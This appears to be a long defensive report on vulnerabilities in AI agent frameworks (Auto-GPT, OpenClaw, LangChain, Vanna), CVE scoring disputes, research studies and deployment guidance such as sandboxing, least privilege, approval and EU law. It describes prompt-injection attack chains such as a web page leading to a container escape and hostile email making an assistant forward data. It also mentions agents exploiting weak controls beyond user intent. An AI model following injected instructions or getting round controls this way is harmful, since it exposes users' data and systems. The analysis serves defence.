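Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to make the default convenient and still "safe enough". Users complained when the maintainers tightened the restrictions on the agent's workspace. The complaints are understandable, since the agent's usefulness comes from how much it can reach, but the users least able to judge whether a default is safe are also the most likely to leave it unchanged.

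Governments and companies acted while the dispute continued. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments in China announced support for businesses built on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by November OpenClaw's blog was describing a Microsoft product built on it. The blog also described a version for large organisations and a release channel with longer support.

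Workplace use makes it harder to keep to the rule of one trusted person per agent. The August release added sessions that several people can share, and the project has since promoted a "Multiplayer" feature. On 26 September, days after the audit summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in the connection to the workplace chat service Slack. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still listed the agent's access among companies' security problems. Steinberger advises companies to give each group its own agent and passwords, and to turn the sandbox on.

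## What vulnerability records capture and miss

Vulnerability records can describe most coding mistakes in agents, the versions affected, and the release that fixes them. But they have no standard place to note that an attack depends on deceiving a model, and the rules for scoring severity are open to dispute about what counts as user involvement in an attack. The prompt injection that made the attack on Auto-GPT possible received no CVE.

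### One flaw, two scores

CVE-2023-37273 let code in Auto-GPT's container rewrite the container's start-up file. GitHub rated its severity 8.1, while NVD rated it 8.8. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023) shows GitHub's score, and the security company Intruder shows NVD's.

Both organisations used version 3.1 of CVSS. FIRST, the American nonprofit that owns CVSS, requires scorers to rate eight properties of a flaw. Seven of the ratings have a numerical value, and the eighth, scope, determines which form of the scoring formula applies. Scope changes when a flaw lets an attacker affect something outside the part of the software that contains the flaw, in this case the computer outside the container. The table gives each organisation's ratings and their values.

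| Property | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Local, 0.55 | Local, 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low, 0.68 | Low, 0.68 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Changed |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (I) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Loss of availability (A) | Low, 0.22 | High, 0.56 |

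GitHub's score takes four steps to calculate:

1. Exploitability, or how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.62 = 1.47.
2. The three losses combined: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.849.
3. Impact, using the formula for a changed scope: 7.52 × (0.849 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.849 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.97.
4. The score: 1.08 × (1.47 + 5.97) = 8.03, which CVSS always rounds up, giving 8.1.

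NVD's ratings raise exploitability to 2.01 and impact to 6.05, giving a score of 8.70, which rounds up to 8.8. User interaction accounts for most of the difference. Changing only the user interaction rating would give 8.7, while changing only the availability rating would give 8.2. Availability matters little here because the losses of confidentiality and integrity already bring the impact close to its maximum.

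NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2023) lists "User Interaction not identified" as the reason for the first change. But the maintainers' advisory on GitHub explains that the attacker gains control of the computer the next time Auto-GPT starts, and somebody normally has to start it. Under FIRST's definition, an attack requires user interaction if anyone other than the attacker, or a process that such a person starts, must take part. The definition makes no exception for ordinary actions, so a restart counts even if it is routine and nobody has to be tricked into it. Continuous mode removed the approval prompts but not the need to restart. Positive Security also described the escape as needing user interaction, though minimal.

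NVD has the better argument on availability. It raised the rating because the record listed "no limiting factors", and an attacker who controls a computer can shut it down or delete its files. CISA's note in MITRE's record also supports the higher rating, since it describes the technical impact as "total". Combining GitHub's rating for user interaction with NVD's for availability gives 8.2, which is probably the fairest score. All of these scores fall in the "high" band, from 7.0 to 8.9, so a company that sorts its repairs by band would have treated the flaw the same way under any of them.

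A larger problem is that both scores leave out the first part of the attack. Both organisations assumed an attacker with local access and some privileges, which fits code already running in the container. But the attacker in Positive Security's demonstration started with only a web page. The same formula gives a critical score of 9.6 for the whole attack by someone on the internet without an account.

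The score of 9.6 is based on the assumption that the attack is easy. FIRST reserves the "high complexity" rating for attacks that depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control, and does not mention language models in its definition. If a scorer counted a model's unpredictability as such a condition, the whole attack would score 8.3. The researchers' high success rate supports the higher score, although they needed some preparation to achieve it.

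Maintainers can reasonably score each flaw separately, since they can fix a start-up file but not GPT-4. However, users face the whole attack, and no record includes a score for it.

### How NVD's analysts judged the other Auto-GPT flaws

NVD's analysts judged attack complexity by looking for obstacles common in ordinary software. For Auto-GPT's fake console messages, they changed GitHub's rating from high to low because they found no need for precise timing, a secret or an intercepted connection. The researchers' difficulty had instead been getting GPT-4 to repeat an exact string in the right place. GitHub's high rating reflected this better, although the analysts' wording suggests that they applied their usual checks correctly.

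Similar severity scores can hide different views of what a flaw does. For CVE-2023-37274, the flaw involving an unchecked file name, GitHub and NVD disagreed on three of the eight properties, but their scores were 7.5 and 7.8 because the disagreements partly cancelled out. GitHub recorded a change of scope, while NVD's analysts did not because they saw no security boundary that the attacker had clearly crossed. Yet the flaw let the model's code replace files outside the workspace and, after a restart, run outside any container.

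Such disagreements are common and not limited to agents. In July 2023 NVD compared its ratings with GitHub's for 40 flaws and found that 242 of the 320 individual ratings matched, or about 76%. It lowered the complexity rating from high to low for at least 13 of the 40 flaws. Several of the reasons it gave were that the analyst lacked information. An agent's score may therefore depend on how clearly the maintainers explain what the model has to do for the attack to work.

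The weakness type in a record can also mislead. MITRE's record classifies the container escape as CWE-94, code injection. That describes how hostile code gets into the container, but the maintainers' mistake was letting that code write to the start-up file. Someone searching the catalogue for file-permission flaws in containers would probably miss it.

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The score leaves out factors such as the number of customers and the cost of a breach, and FIRST expects organisations to adjust it for their own systems. For an agent, the most important adjustment is for the accounts and files it can reach. A company's security staff might make that adjustment, but a person running OpenClaw at home probably won't.

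### Old mistakes in new software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) looked for new classes of coding weakness specific to software that uses language models and found none. It covered 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that contained words such as "gpt", "openai" or "langchain". Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases. Command injection, unsafe loading of saved data, cross-site scripting and path traversal were also frequent.

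This finding fits the history of Auto-GPT and LangChain, but the labels alone are a weak test of it. Whoever writes an advisory picks the label from an existing catalogue, and would probably give an unfamiliar mistake the nearest familiar label.

Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 advisories and labelled each with one or more risks from a list published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The list covers risks in applications built on language models.

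| Risk | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A weakness in a model, tool or library that others build on | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than it should | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Outside text changes what the model does | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Private data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | An attacker can use up resources or money | 17 |
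| Improper output handling | The program uses the model's reply without checking it | 12 |

The rest were data poisoning and weaknesses in stored document data. The supply chain figure is the least informative, because nearly every advisory about an open-source package concerns something other developers build on.

Combinations of weaknesses are more informative about how the attacks work than single weaknesses are. Seven advisories involved prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency together, the same three weaknesses that LangChain's maths component had combined in 2023.

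GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, its versions, the severity and the type of weakness, but none for the model's part in an attack. The researchers give the example of a flaw in spacy-llm, a library for processing text with language models. The advisory correctly lists the flaw as code injection, but that label doesn't show that the attack involves prompt templates and text from a model. To find such cases, the researchers had to classify 133 packages by hand and then read the advisories.

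An extra field would let a company search for flaws that a stranger's email or web page might trigger through an agent, even if the agent accepts no connections from the internet. At present, its staff would have to read each description and hope it mentions the model.

### When the attack needs a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attacks on known vulnerabilities had to involve a model. The study gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities from NVD, GitHub and OSV, all in 230 open-source components listed on huntr, the website that pays researchers for finding flaws. Five security researchers examined the descriptions, demonstrations and fixes.

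Of the 2,888 records, 116 were judged to concern software built on language models. In 41 of these, the attack needed a model. The model wrote code or an expression in 20 cases, wrote a database query in seven, and chose an action or filled in its details in another seven. In the remaining seven, the program displayed or interpreted the model's reply unsafely. LangChain's maths flaw is among the 41.

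Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% were critical and 65.9% were injection or execution weaknesses. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much more often these flaws were critical than other flaws.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Shifat and colleagues found nothing new in the code because they classified the programming mistakes, while Ma and colleagues describe a distinct group of flaws because they classified the routes to those mistakes. The maths flaw belongs in both accounts, because running untrusted text as code is an old mistake and getting that text from a language model is a new way to reach it. The injection weaknesses that dominate Ma and colleagues' group are also among the most common in Shifat and colleagues' advisories.

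| | Shifat and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Advisories containing certain words | Flaws in components on huntr's list |
| Records collected | 295 | 2,888 |
| Main question | What kind of mistake and risk is involved? | Does the attack need a model? |
| Main result | No new class of coding weakness | 41 attacks needed a model |
| Share rated critical | About 20% of all records | 51.2% of the 41 |

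The 41 are only 1.4% of the flaws that Ma and colleagues collected, but this is a poor estimate for agents because huntr's list also covers general software for machine learning and computing. Of the flaws collected, 2,772 had nothing to do with language models, and the 41 make up 35% of the remaining 116. An attack on an agent through its web page, like the one on OpenClaw's Control UI, would not count towards the 41 because no model takes part.

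Both methods miss cases. A keyword search finds an advisory only if it contains one of the chosen words, so the search could miss a path traversal flaw in an agent if the advisory described only the file function. The search also returned 35 advisories for packages unrelated to language models. The researchers removed these from their sample by hand, but they had no way to count the advisories the search had missed.

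Ma and colleagues searched by component name, which avoids that problem but leaves out any project that huntr does not list. They also left unclear cases out of the 41, which helps avoid false examples but makes 41 a minimum. Excluding those cases may also have raised the critical share, because the model's role is usually clear in a report that demonstrates a complete takeover but may not be in a vague report of a minor flaw.

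The 51.2% also depends on scoring habits. For example, LangChain's maths flaw received a 9.8 because scorers assumed that strangers could reach the component. With only 41 flaws, different assumptions about a handful would change the percentage noticeably. The figure is good evidence that scorers consider these flaws serious, but it is a less reliable guide to how much harm they do.

### Fixes that block only the reported attack

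A vulnerability record usually gives a version in which the flaw is fixed, but not how thorough the fix is. Ma and colleagues tested how thoroughly AI tools repair flaws in code. For each of 116 flaws, they wrote several variations of the original attack and tests of the program's normal functions. A repair counted as successful only if it stopped every variation and passed the tests of normal functions.

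Across 20 combinations of tool and model, the average repair success rate was 25.8% for flaws that needed a model in the attack, 10.8 percentage points lower than for other flaws in software built on language models. In the most common kind of failure, the program still worked, but so did at least one variation of the attack. A record based only on the original demonstration could have listed such a repair as a fix.

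In LlamaIndex, for example, a database command written by a model could create files on the server. An AI tool's attempted fix blocked any query containing certain dangerous words, including harmless queries. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's own permission check to refuse the dangerous action. The two approaches differ in the same way as AutoGPT's blocklist and a container.

Flaws that need a model to exploit may be harder to repair because the fixes are larger. Developers changed a median of 43 lines to repair them, compared with 14 for other flaws. But the difficulty also depends on the repair tool. The gap nearly disappeared with the best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which repaired 53.7% of the flaws that needed a model and 56.0% of the others. Stronger models have appeared since.

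### One flaw in Vanna, two CVEs

The records also depend on where researchers look. huntr's payments draw researchers to the projects on its list, so a project with few CVEs may just have had fewer people looking at it.

Researchers who use different channels can also report the same flaw without knowing of each other. This happened with Vanna, a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. A model turns the question into a database query, and Vanna then has a model write Python code to chart the results. Vanna ran that code without a sandbox, and charts were on by default. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) explains that anyone who could ask a question could influence the chart code and so run their own code on the computer.

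JFrog, a software security company, expected to find a flaw in the database queries but found one in the charts. Its report became CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu, the lead researcher on the study of eleven frameworks, independently found the same flaw and reported it through huntr, where it received a second CVE number, CVE-2024-5826. JFrog says this number appeared after its own.

This duplication was probably an accident of timing, and neither party gained much from it. But it can mislead users, and so can the extra CVE numbers for LangChain's PALChain and Langflow's code check. The CVE system can mark a duplicate as rejected, as it did for LangChain's database flaw, but only after someone notices the overlap.

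Duplicates also distort research. Ma and colleagues merged records that referred to each other or linked to the same discussion or code change, and checked the rest by hand. Automatic matching can easily miss duplicates that cite separate reports, as JFrog's and huntr's records may do. Any count of CVEs in agent software therefore only approximates the number of flaws.

Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog by publishing a guide to running the library more safely. JFrog's account mentions no change to the code. The guide helped developers who read it, but those who only upgraded to a new version would have remained exposed. The fixed-version field in a vulnerability record is poorly suited to this kind of response, because the remedy is to run the program differently.

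### Reports that describe no real flaw

Maintainers of popular agents also have to deal with incorrect reports, and OpenClaw's team closed many as invalid. Some of the reports it received were produced by AI tools, but the team's figures do not show how many. Rejecting every AI-written report would have lost useful ones, since the team also accepted reports of flaws that AISLE's AI system had found.

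A CVE number does not prove that anyone has confirmed a flaw, and some false reports reach the public databases. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that JFrog found an AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws with CVEs from one GitHub repository, and that the entries had still reached NVD. Constantin says AI coding agents are the ones likely to be fooled. An experienced programmer might first check whether the code in question exists, but an agent that maintains a company's software might change working code to fix a flaw that isn't there.

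### Whether prompt injection deserves a CVE

OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). In June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). People who agree that prompt injection is dangerous can still disagree about whether it should have a CVE when the surrounding code works as its developers intended.

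OpenClaw's maintainers accept a report only if an attacker crosses a boundary the project has promised to defend. When LangChain's maintainers disclosed the December 2025 flaw, they also looked for a fault they could repair, and they attributed the flaw to their saving functions rather than to prompt injection.

Researchers also tend to look for a fault outside the model. Ma and colleagues started their tests from a prewritten malicious reply and checked whether the rest of the program handled it safely. They treated whether a real model would write such a reply as a separate question. Shifat and colleagues want more detail about the model's role, and argue that records need OWASP's categories as well as the CWE label.

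JFrog classifies prompt injection by its consequences, calling it "isolated" if the model can only produce text and "integrated" if the model's output leads to commands or decisions. Integrated prompt injection can be a severe security problem. This test works well for Vanna, since a user who asks for a chart has no reason to expect system commands. It is too broad for agents, because their purpose is to act on a model's output. Under JFrog's definition, every copy of Auto-GPT had an integrated prompt injection problem, including those whose containers worked properly.

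The main argument against giving prompt injection its own CVEs is that users could do little about them. Users check a CVE record to learn which versions are vulnerable and which one to install. If every version of every agent that reads web pages is vulnerable and no release fixes it, a scanner would raise a permanent alarm that the user could clear only by giving up the program. Users who see many such alarms may start to ignore the ones they can act on.

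However, companies often rely on these records to decide what to fix. CISA's list of exploited flaws identifies them by CVE number, so an attack that uses prompt injection alone has no obvious place there. The best documented Langflow flaws on the list can be exploited without a language model. The small number of known incidents in Coker's headline may mean that prompt injection attacks are rare, or it may mean that nobody records them in a standard way.

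Developers can make prompt injection more or less dangerous without eliminating it. In CVE-2026-45006, OpenClaw's maintainers could not stop hostile text from reaching the model, but they could restrict the model's access to the Gateway's settings. The flaw warranted a CVE number because it was a specific weakness that a later version fixed.

A boundary test is therefore the best basis for assigning CVEs, provided that maintainers do not define the boundaries so narrowly that nothing counts as crossing them. If a project says that a web page cannot make its agent send email without approval, and a page does so, users need a record and a fix even if no one can identify a faulty line of code. If the project makes no such promise, a CVE adds little. Users would learn more if the project told them, before they connect an account, what a stranger's text could make the agent do with it.

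## Deployment rules that followed, and whether they are kept

Since 2023, security organisations and governments have published broadly similar advice on running agents safely. Following it would have prevented or limited many of the attacks on Auto-GPT, LangChain and Langflow. Developers follow it unevenly and often leave users to turn on the safer settings. Nearly all of it is voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 2026 has required companies to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

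### How the advice took shape

On 1 August 2023, about a month after Positive Security published its attack on Auto-GPT, OWASP (2023) released version 1.0 of its list of risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection was first on the list, and insecure output handling was second. Insecure output handling means failing to check a model's reply, and this failure had exposed LangChain's maths component.

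In October, OWASP (2023) published version 1.1 of its list of ten threats. A team of nearly 500 experts had proposed 43 threats and voted until ten remained, so the order reflected their judgement rather than a count of attacks. The list's recommended reading includes Snyk's entry on a code execution flaw in LangChain and LangChain's instructions for adding human approval to an agent's tools.

OWASP has since published two more editions, the 2025 edition in November 2024 (Trend Micro, *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*) and the next in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The ranks of the three risks that matter most for agents have changed as follows.

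| Risk | 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Insecure (later "improper") output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The 2026 ranks come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A risk can drop in rank because others rise past it, so the lower rank of output handling does not mean that developers have solved the problem.

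For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Coker reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight it hard, so few clear cases reach public databases. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because the databases would look much the same if the attacks were simply rare.

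OWASP also published a separate list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes "unexpected code execution" among its ten risks and gives remote code execution in AutoGPT as the example.

Governments followed on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), contains about a hundred recommendations for organisations that build or run agents. The agencies refer readers to existing frameworks for general security controls, including the "zero trust" guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network.

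The agencies wrote for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. A large company could work through a hundred recommendations, but a volunteer maintainer or someone running OpenClaw at home probably could not. Five rules cover most of the overlap between this advice and the lessons from cases since 2023.

### Checking what the model returns

In 2023 OWASP told developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to "apply proper input validation on responses coming from the model to backend functions". The advice has changed little. *Safeguarding the Future*, a summary from the IT auditors' association ISACA, lists the same validation step for the 2025 edition of OWASP's guidance.

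NVIDIA gave more specific instructions in 2025, based on assessments of dozens of AI applications by its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It said the program should work out what the model is asking for and match it to "a predefined set of safe, explicitly permitted functions", rather than run the model's reply as code.

Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* describes a small health-tracking application built this way. Its agent has 12 read-only tools. When the model requests a day's sleep record, ordinary code first checks that the date is real. This prevents a hostile reply from putting a database command in the date, though it could still request the wrong day. Other checks limit each request to 365 days of data or 50 records.

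The drawback is that the agent can do only what its developer foresaw. That suits an application for looking up health records, but a general-purpose agent like Auto-GPT would lose much of its appeal, because its users expected it to write and run programs for tasks that nobody had planned for.

Format checks also work much better for some requests than for others. A program can easily recognise a valid date, but an email that leaks a company's plans may be as well formed as any other. For actions like sending email, developers have to rely more on limiting access and asking for approval.

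NVIDIA's assessments suggest that developers still break this rule. The red team described running model-written code with too little isolation as one of its "most serious and recurring issues". Developers often ran such code to draw charts at first, then extended its use to calculations, database queries and data analysis. NVIDIA did not say how many applications were affected, so its account doesn't show how common the mistake is.

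*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding agents, reviewed 142 studies and found that most of the proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Such defences can catch attacks that a fixed rule would miss, but a developer who depends on them alone is still trusting a model's output, which OWASP advised against in 2023.

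### Isolating the code

Velida quotes OWASP's guidelines for agents: "Never run as root. Run code in sandboxed containers with strict limits". Root is the administrator account. The limits should cover network access and, where possible, confine the agent to one working folder. NVIDIA also requires a secure sandbox for any application that must run generated code.

The government agencies apply the same idea to whole agents. They recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems. They also recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs that record their actions, so that an attacker who takes over an agent cannot erase the evidence.

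Isolation takes time to set up and removes abilities that users may want. A coding agent without network access cannot download a missing library, and one confined to a single folder cannot organize files elsewhere on the disk. Stronger isolation can also slow the program down, as the comparison of eleven frameworks showed.

Sandboxing defaults have not steadily improved. Auto-GPT isolated the Python code its model wrote in 2023, but OpenClaw, Langflow and MetaGPT still ran code without a sandbox in later years. These four projects are prominent, but they are too few to show what share of all agents run in a sandbox.

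Even a careful developer may apply only part of the rule. Velida's application runs in a container without administrator privileges and with strict limits on memory and processing. Velida acknowledges that the container's network access could be restricted to the few outside addresses it needs, and that most of its file system could be made read-only. These gaps matter less in an application that never runs generated code.

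Isolation also helps when no attacker is involved. After an incident in August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may exploit software flaws or weak controls to reach an objective in ways their users did not intend.

### Granting less access

In their joint guidance, the agencies say to "limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required" for the task and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. For powerful actions, they recommend temporary passwords or keys that the agent receives only when it needs them. They also say agents should not be allowed to change their own privileges. OpenClaw broke this last rule with CVE-2026-45006, a flaw that let its model change settings reserved for the owner.

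OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* explains the idea with an assistant that summarises email. Its mail tool can also send messages, so hostile text in one email could make the assistant search the inbox and forward private information. OWASP suggests three remedies: a tool that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send".

The first two are more reliable because they do not depend on anyone noticing an attack. OWASP also tells developers to enforce permissions in the mail service or database "rather than relying on an LLM" to decide what is allowed. With a read-only login, the mail service would block the message even if the model followed an attacker's instructions to send it.

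This rule limits usefulness the most. People install OpenClaw because it can answer their messages and manage their calendars, and it can't do either with read-only access. The agencies go further and say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would rule out giving an agent an ordinary work inbox, which almost always contains something sensitive.

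Until security methods and standards mature, the agencies recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a more gradual approach, in which organisations start with clearly defined, lower-risk tasks and widen the agent's access later.

Current practice is often looser. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP found many agents inherit the login details of a person or another system. Such an agent can do anything that person or system can, and the records may not show which of them acted. The article gives no figure for how many agents do this.

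Developers also tend to make tight limits optional. Anthropic tells people who deploy its agents that they can restrict the agents "when needed", for example by sharing only the necessary folders or allowing connections to only a few addresses. Optional limits are reasonable for a toolkit with many uses, but they protect only people who read and follow the instructions.

One of Anthropic's suggestions is to keep the key to an online service away from the agent. The deployer runs a separate program, called a proxy, that adds the key to each request. This makes the agent only slightly less useful, because it can still use the service. It never sees the key, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing the key. The attacker might still misuse the service through the agent, so the proxy should also limit which requests it passes on.

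### Choosing what needs approval

In 2023 OWASP advised developers to "require a human to approve all actions before they are taken". In the 2025 edition, OWASP changed "all actions" to "high-impact actions". The 2023 version was not entirely consistent, since in the entry on prompt injection OWASP recommended human approval only for privileged operations, such as sending or deleting email.

OWASP gave no reason for the change, but it fits the later evidence that people stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. Other organisations use similar wording. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, written for Android developers, calls for human approval of all high-impact operations.

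Deciding which actions have a high impact is difficult. The joint guidance leaves that decision to the system's designers or operators and prohibits the agent from making it. Its examples are system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the network. The last is very broad, because an agent that browses the web sends data out with nearly every step. A developer who applied the rule strictly would be back to asking about almost everything.

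Developers can avoid many approval prompts by leaving dangerous actions out of the agent. In Velida's application, users can delete a conversation by pressing a button, but the agent has no tool for doing so. Because the agent can only read data, Velida did not add approval prompts.

Coding agents can't avoid the problem so easily, and their developers increasingly use a second model to review actions. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code, and OpenClaw offers it as an option. The agencies accept automatic review for moderate-stakes actions but want a person to approve high-stakes actions as well. A default that lets the reviewing model allow any action it considers safe does not fully meet that standard, even if the model catches more dangerous commands than a tired user would.

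Compliance also depends on how people use a product. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, defined by what a person still has to approve. At level three, a developer supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level four, the developer sees only the finished result, so a harmful command may already have run. Because the same coding agent can work at either level, a survey of product features would not show how many people follow this rule.

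### A contact and a way to update

The joint guidance covers updates more fully than contacts for reporting flaws. It tells organisations to keep a list of trusted outside components, check that they are up to date, and be able to return to an earlier version if an agent starts behaving unpredictably.

Publishing an email address takes almost no effort, but answering the messages can take a lot of time, as OpenClaw's maintainers found. Security fixes can also break users' working applications.

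OpenClaw and AutoGPT have both improved their processes for handling security reports. But a security contact is of little use if nobody replies, as the Zero Day Initiative found with Langflow.

The problem is older than agents. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports in 698 Python packages, which found that more than half of the flaws had no fix when they became public. They also cite research showing delays in GitHub's review of advisories can hold up warnings to users. By these standards, Auto-GPT's volunteers did well to fix both container escapes before the details became public.

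### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer, which for software means the company that supplies it under its own name, must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting. It does so through a single online platform, which passes the report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Suppose a company learns at 9 am on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its agent software. It then has three deadlines:

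1. By 9 am on Tuesday, it must send an early warning.
2. By 9 am on Thursday, it must describe the flaw, the attack and any steps that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it must send a final report on the flaw's severity and impact.

The company must also inform the affected users. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the smallest companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

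The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration does not count. On the public record, Auto-GPT's container escapes and LangChain's maths flaw would therefore not have required a report. The Act is meant to cover attacks like those on Langflow, although the ones CISA had listed by August 2026 came before the duty began.

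The duty applies even to flaws without a CVE number, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An attack that relied on prompt injection alone would seem to fit that definition, though how regulators would treat one is less certain.

The Act does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Accepting donations without seeking a profit does not make a project commercial, but giving away a program to earn money from related services can. Someone who shares a hobby project, as Nakajima did with BabyAGI, would normally have no duties under the Act. LangChain is harder to classify, because a company with outside investors publishes the library for free.

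The Act recognises "open-source software stewards" as a category between volunteers and manufacturers. These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for free software that others use commercially. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, but it cannot be fined. On the Act's wording, these duties apply from December 2027, more than a year after manufacturers had to begin reporting.

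From that date, manufacturers must also supply products with secure default settings, publish a contact for vulnerability reports and provide free security updates. They must take care when they build open-source components into their products, report any flaws they find to the maintainers and share the fixes they write. These duties could help volunteer projects, but they could also bring more reports to maintainers who already have too many.

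Companies send their reports to the authorities and not to a public database, so outsiders can't easily check whether they comply with the reporting duty. The deadline for the final report starts only when a fix or workaround exists, so it puts little pressure on a company that has neither. The duty to repair flaws without delay takes effect with the rest of the Act in 2027.

### Warnings and safe defaults

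Many agent projects deal with risk by warning users, as Auto-GPT's developers and LangChain's maintainers did with the label "experimental". The user then decides whether to accept the risk.

This approach makes sense because many volunteers would not publish at all if they had to make every experiment safe for every use. A clear warning also lets skilled users try new ideas early. The EU followed similar reasoning when it exempted non-commercial software.

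OWASP's first list gave disclaimers some support by including "disclaimers on risk" in its entry on overreliance, alongside oversight and continuous validation. But that entry concerns people who trust a model's incorrect statements or faulty code. A warning can prompt someone to check a fact, but it can't stop hostile code that is already running.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Warnings also never reach many of the people at risk. Someone who sends a private message to an OpenClaw user has not agreed to let an agent read it, or to the risk that an attacker will make the agent pass it on.

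The people who do see the warning may be unable to judge it. Jha and colleagues note that AI tools now let people with little or no programming experience build and publish applications. They cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications made with such tools. The audit counted minor and serious flaws alike, so it does not show how many of the applications were dangerous, but it suggests that their makers needed more than a warning.

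The opposing view is that developers of popular software must make its default settings safe. The agencies tell organisations to "set system configurations to fail-safe by default", so that an agent stops and asks a person when it is unsure. OpenClaw's maintainers partly accept this view, but they also have to keep the defaults convenient.

The two sides differ most over when an experiment becomes a product. EU law decides this by commercial activity, which is easier to establish than popularity but does not measure how many people are exposed. A hobby project with hundreds of thousands of users may therefore have no duties, even though a company with fifty customers has many. A popularity test would also be flawed, because a project can become famous in two weeks, as Auto-GPT did, without gaining any money or staff to meet new duties.

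Safe defaults do not always take much time or money. In June 2023, Auto-GPT's volunteers kept shell commands off unless the user turned them on. Experienced users only had to change a setting, and everyone else was protected from a powerful feature they might never have needed. LangChain later took a similar approach by making users opt in to running Python. A sandbox that works on every computer takes more time and money to build and maintain, so it is fairer to expect one from a funded company than from a volunteer in the first weeks of a project.
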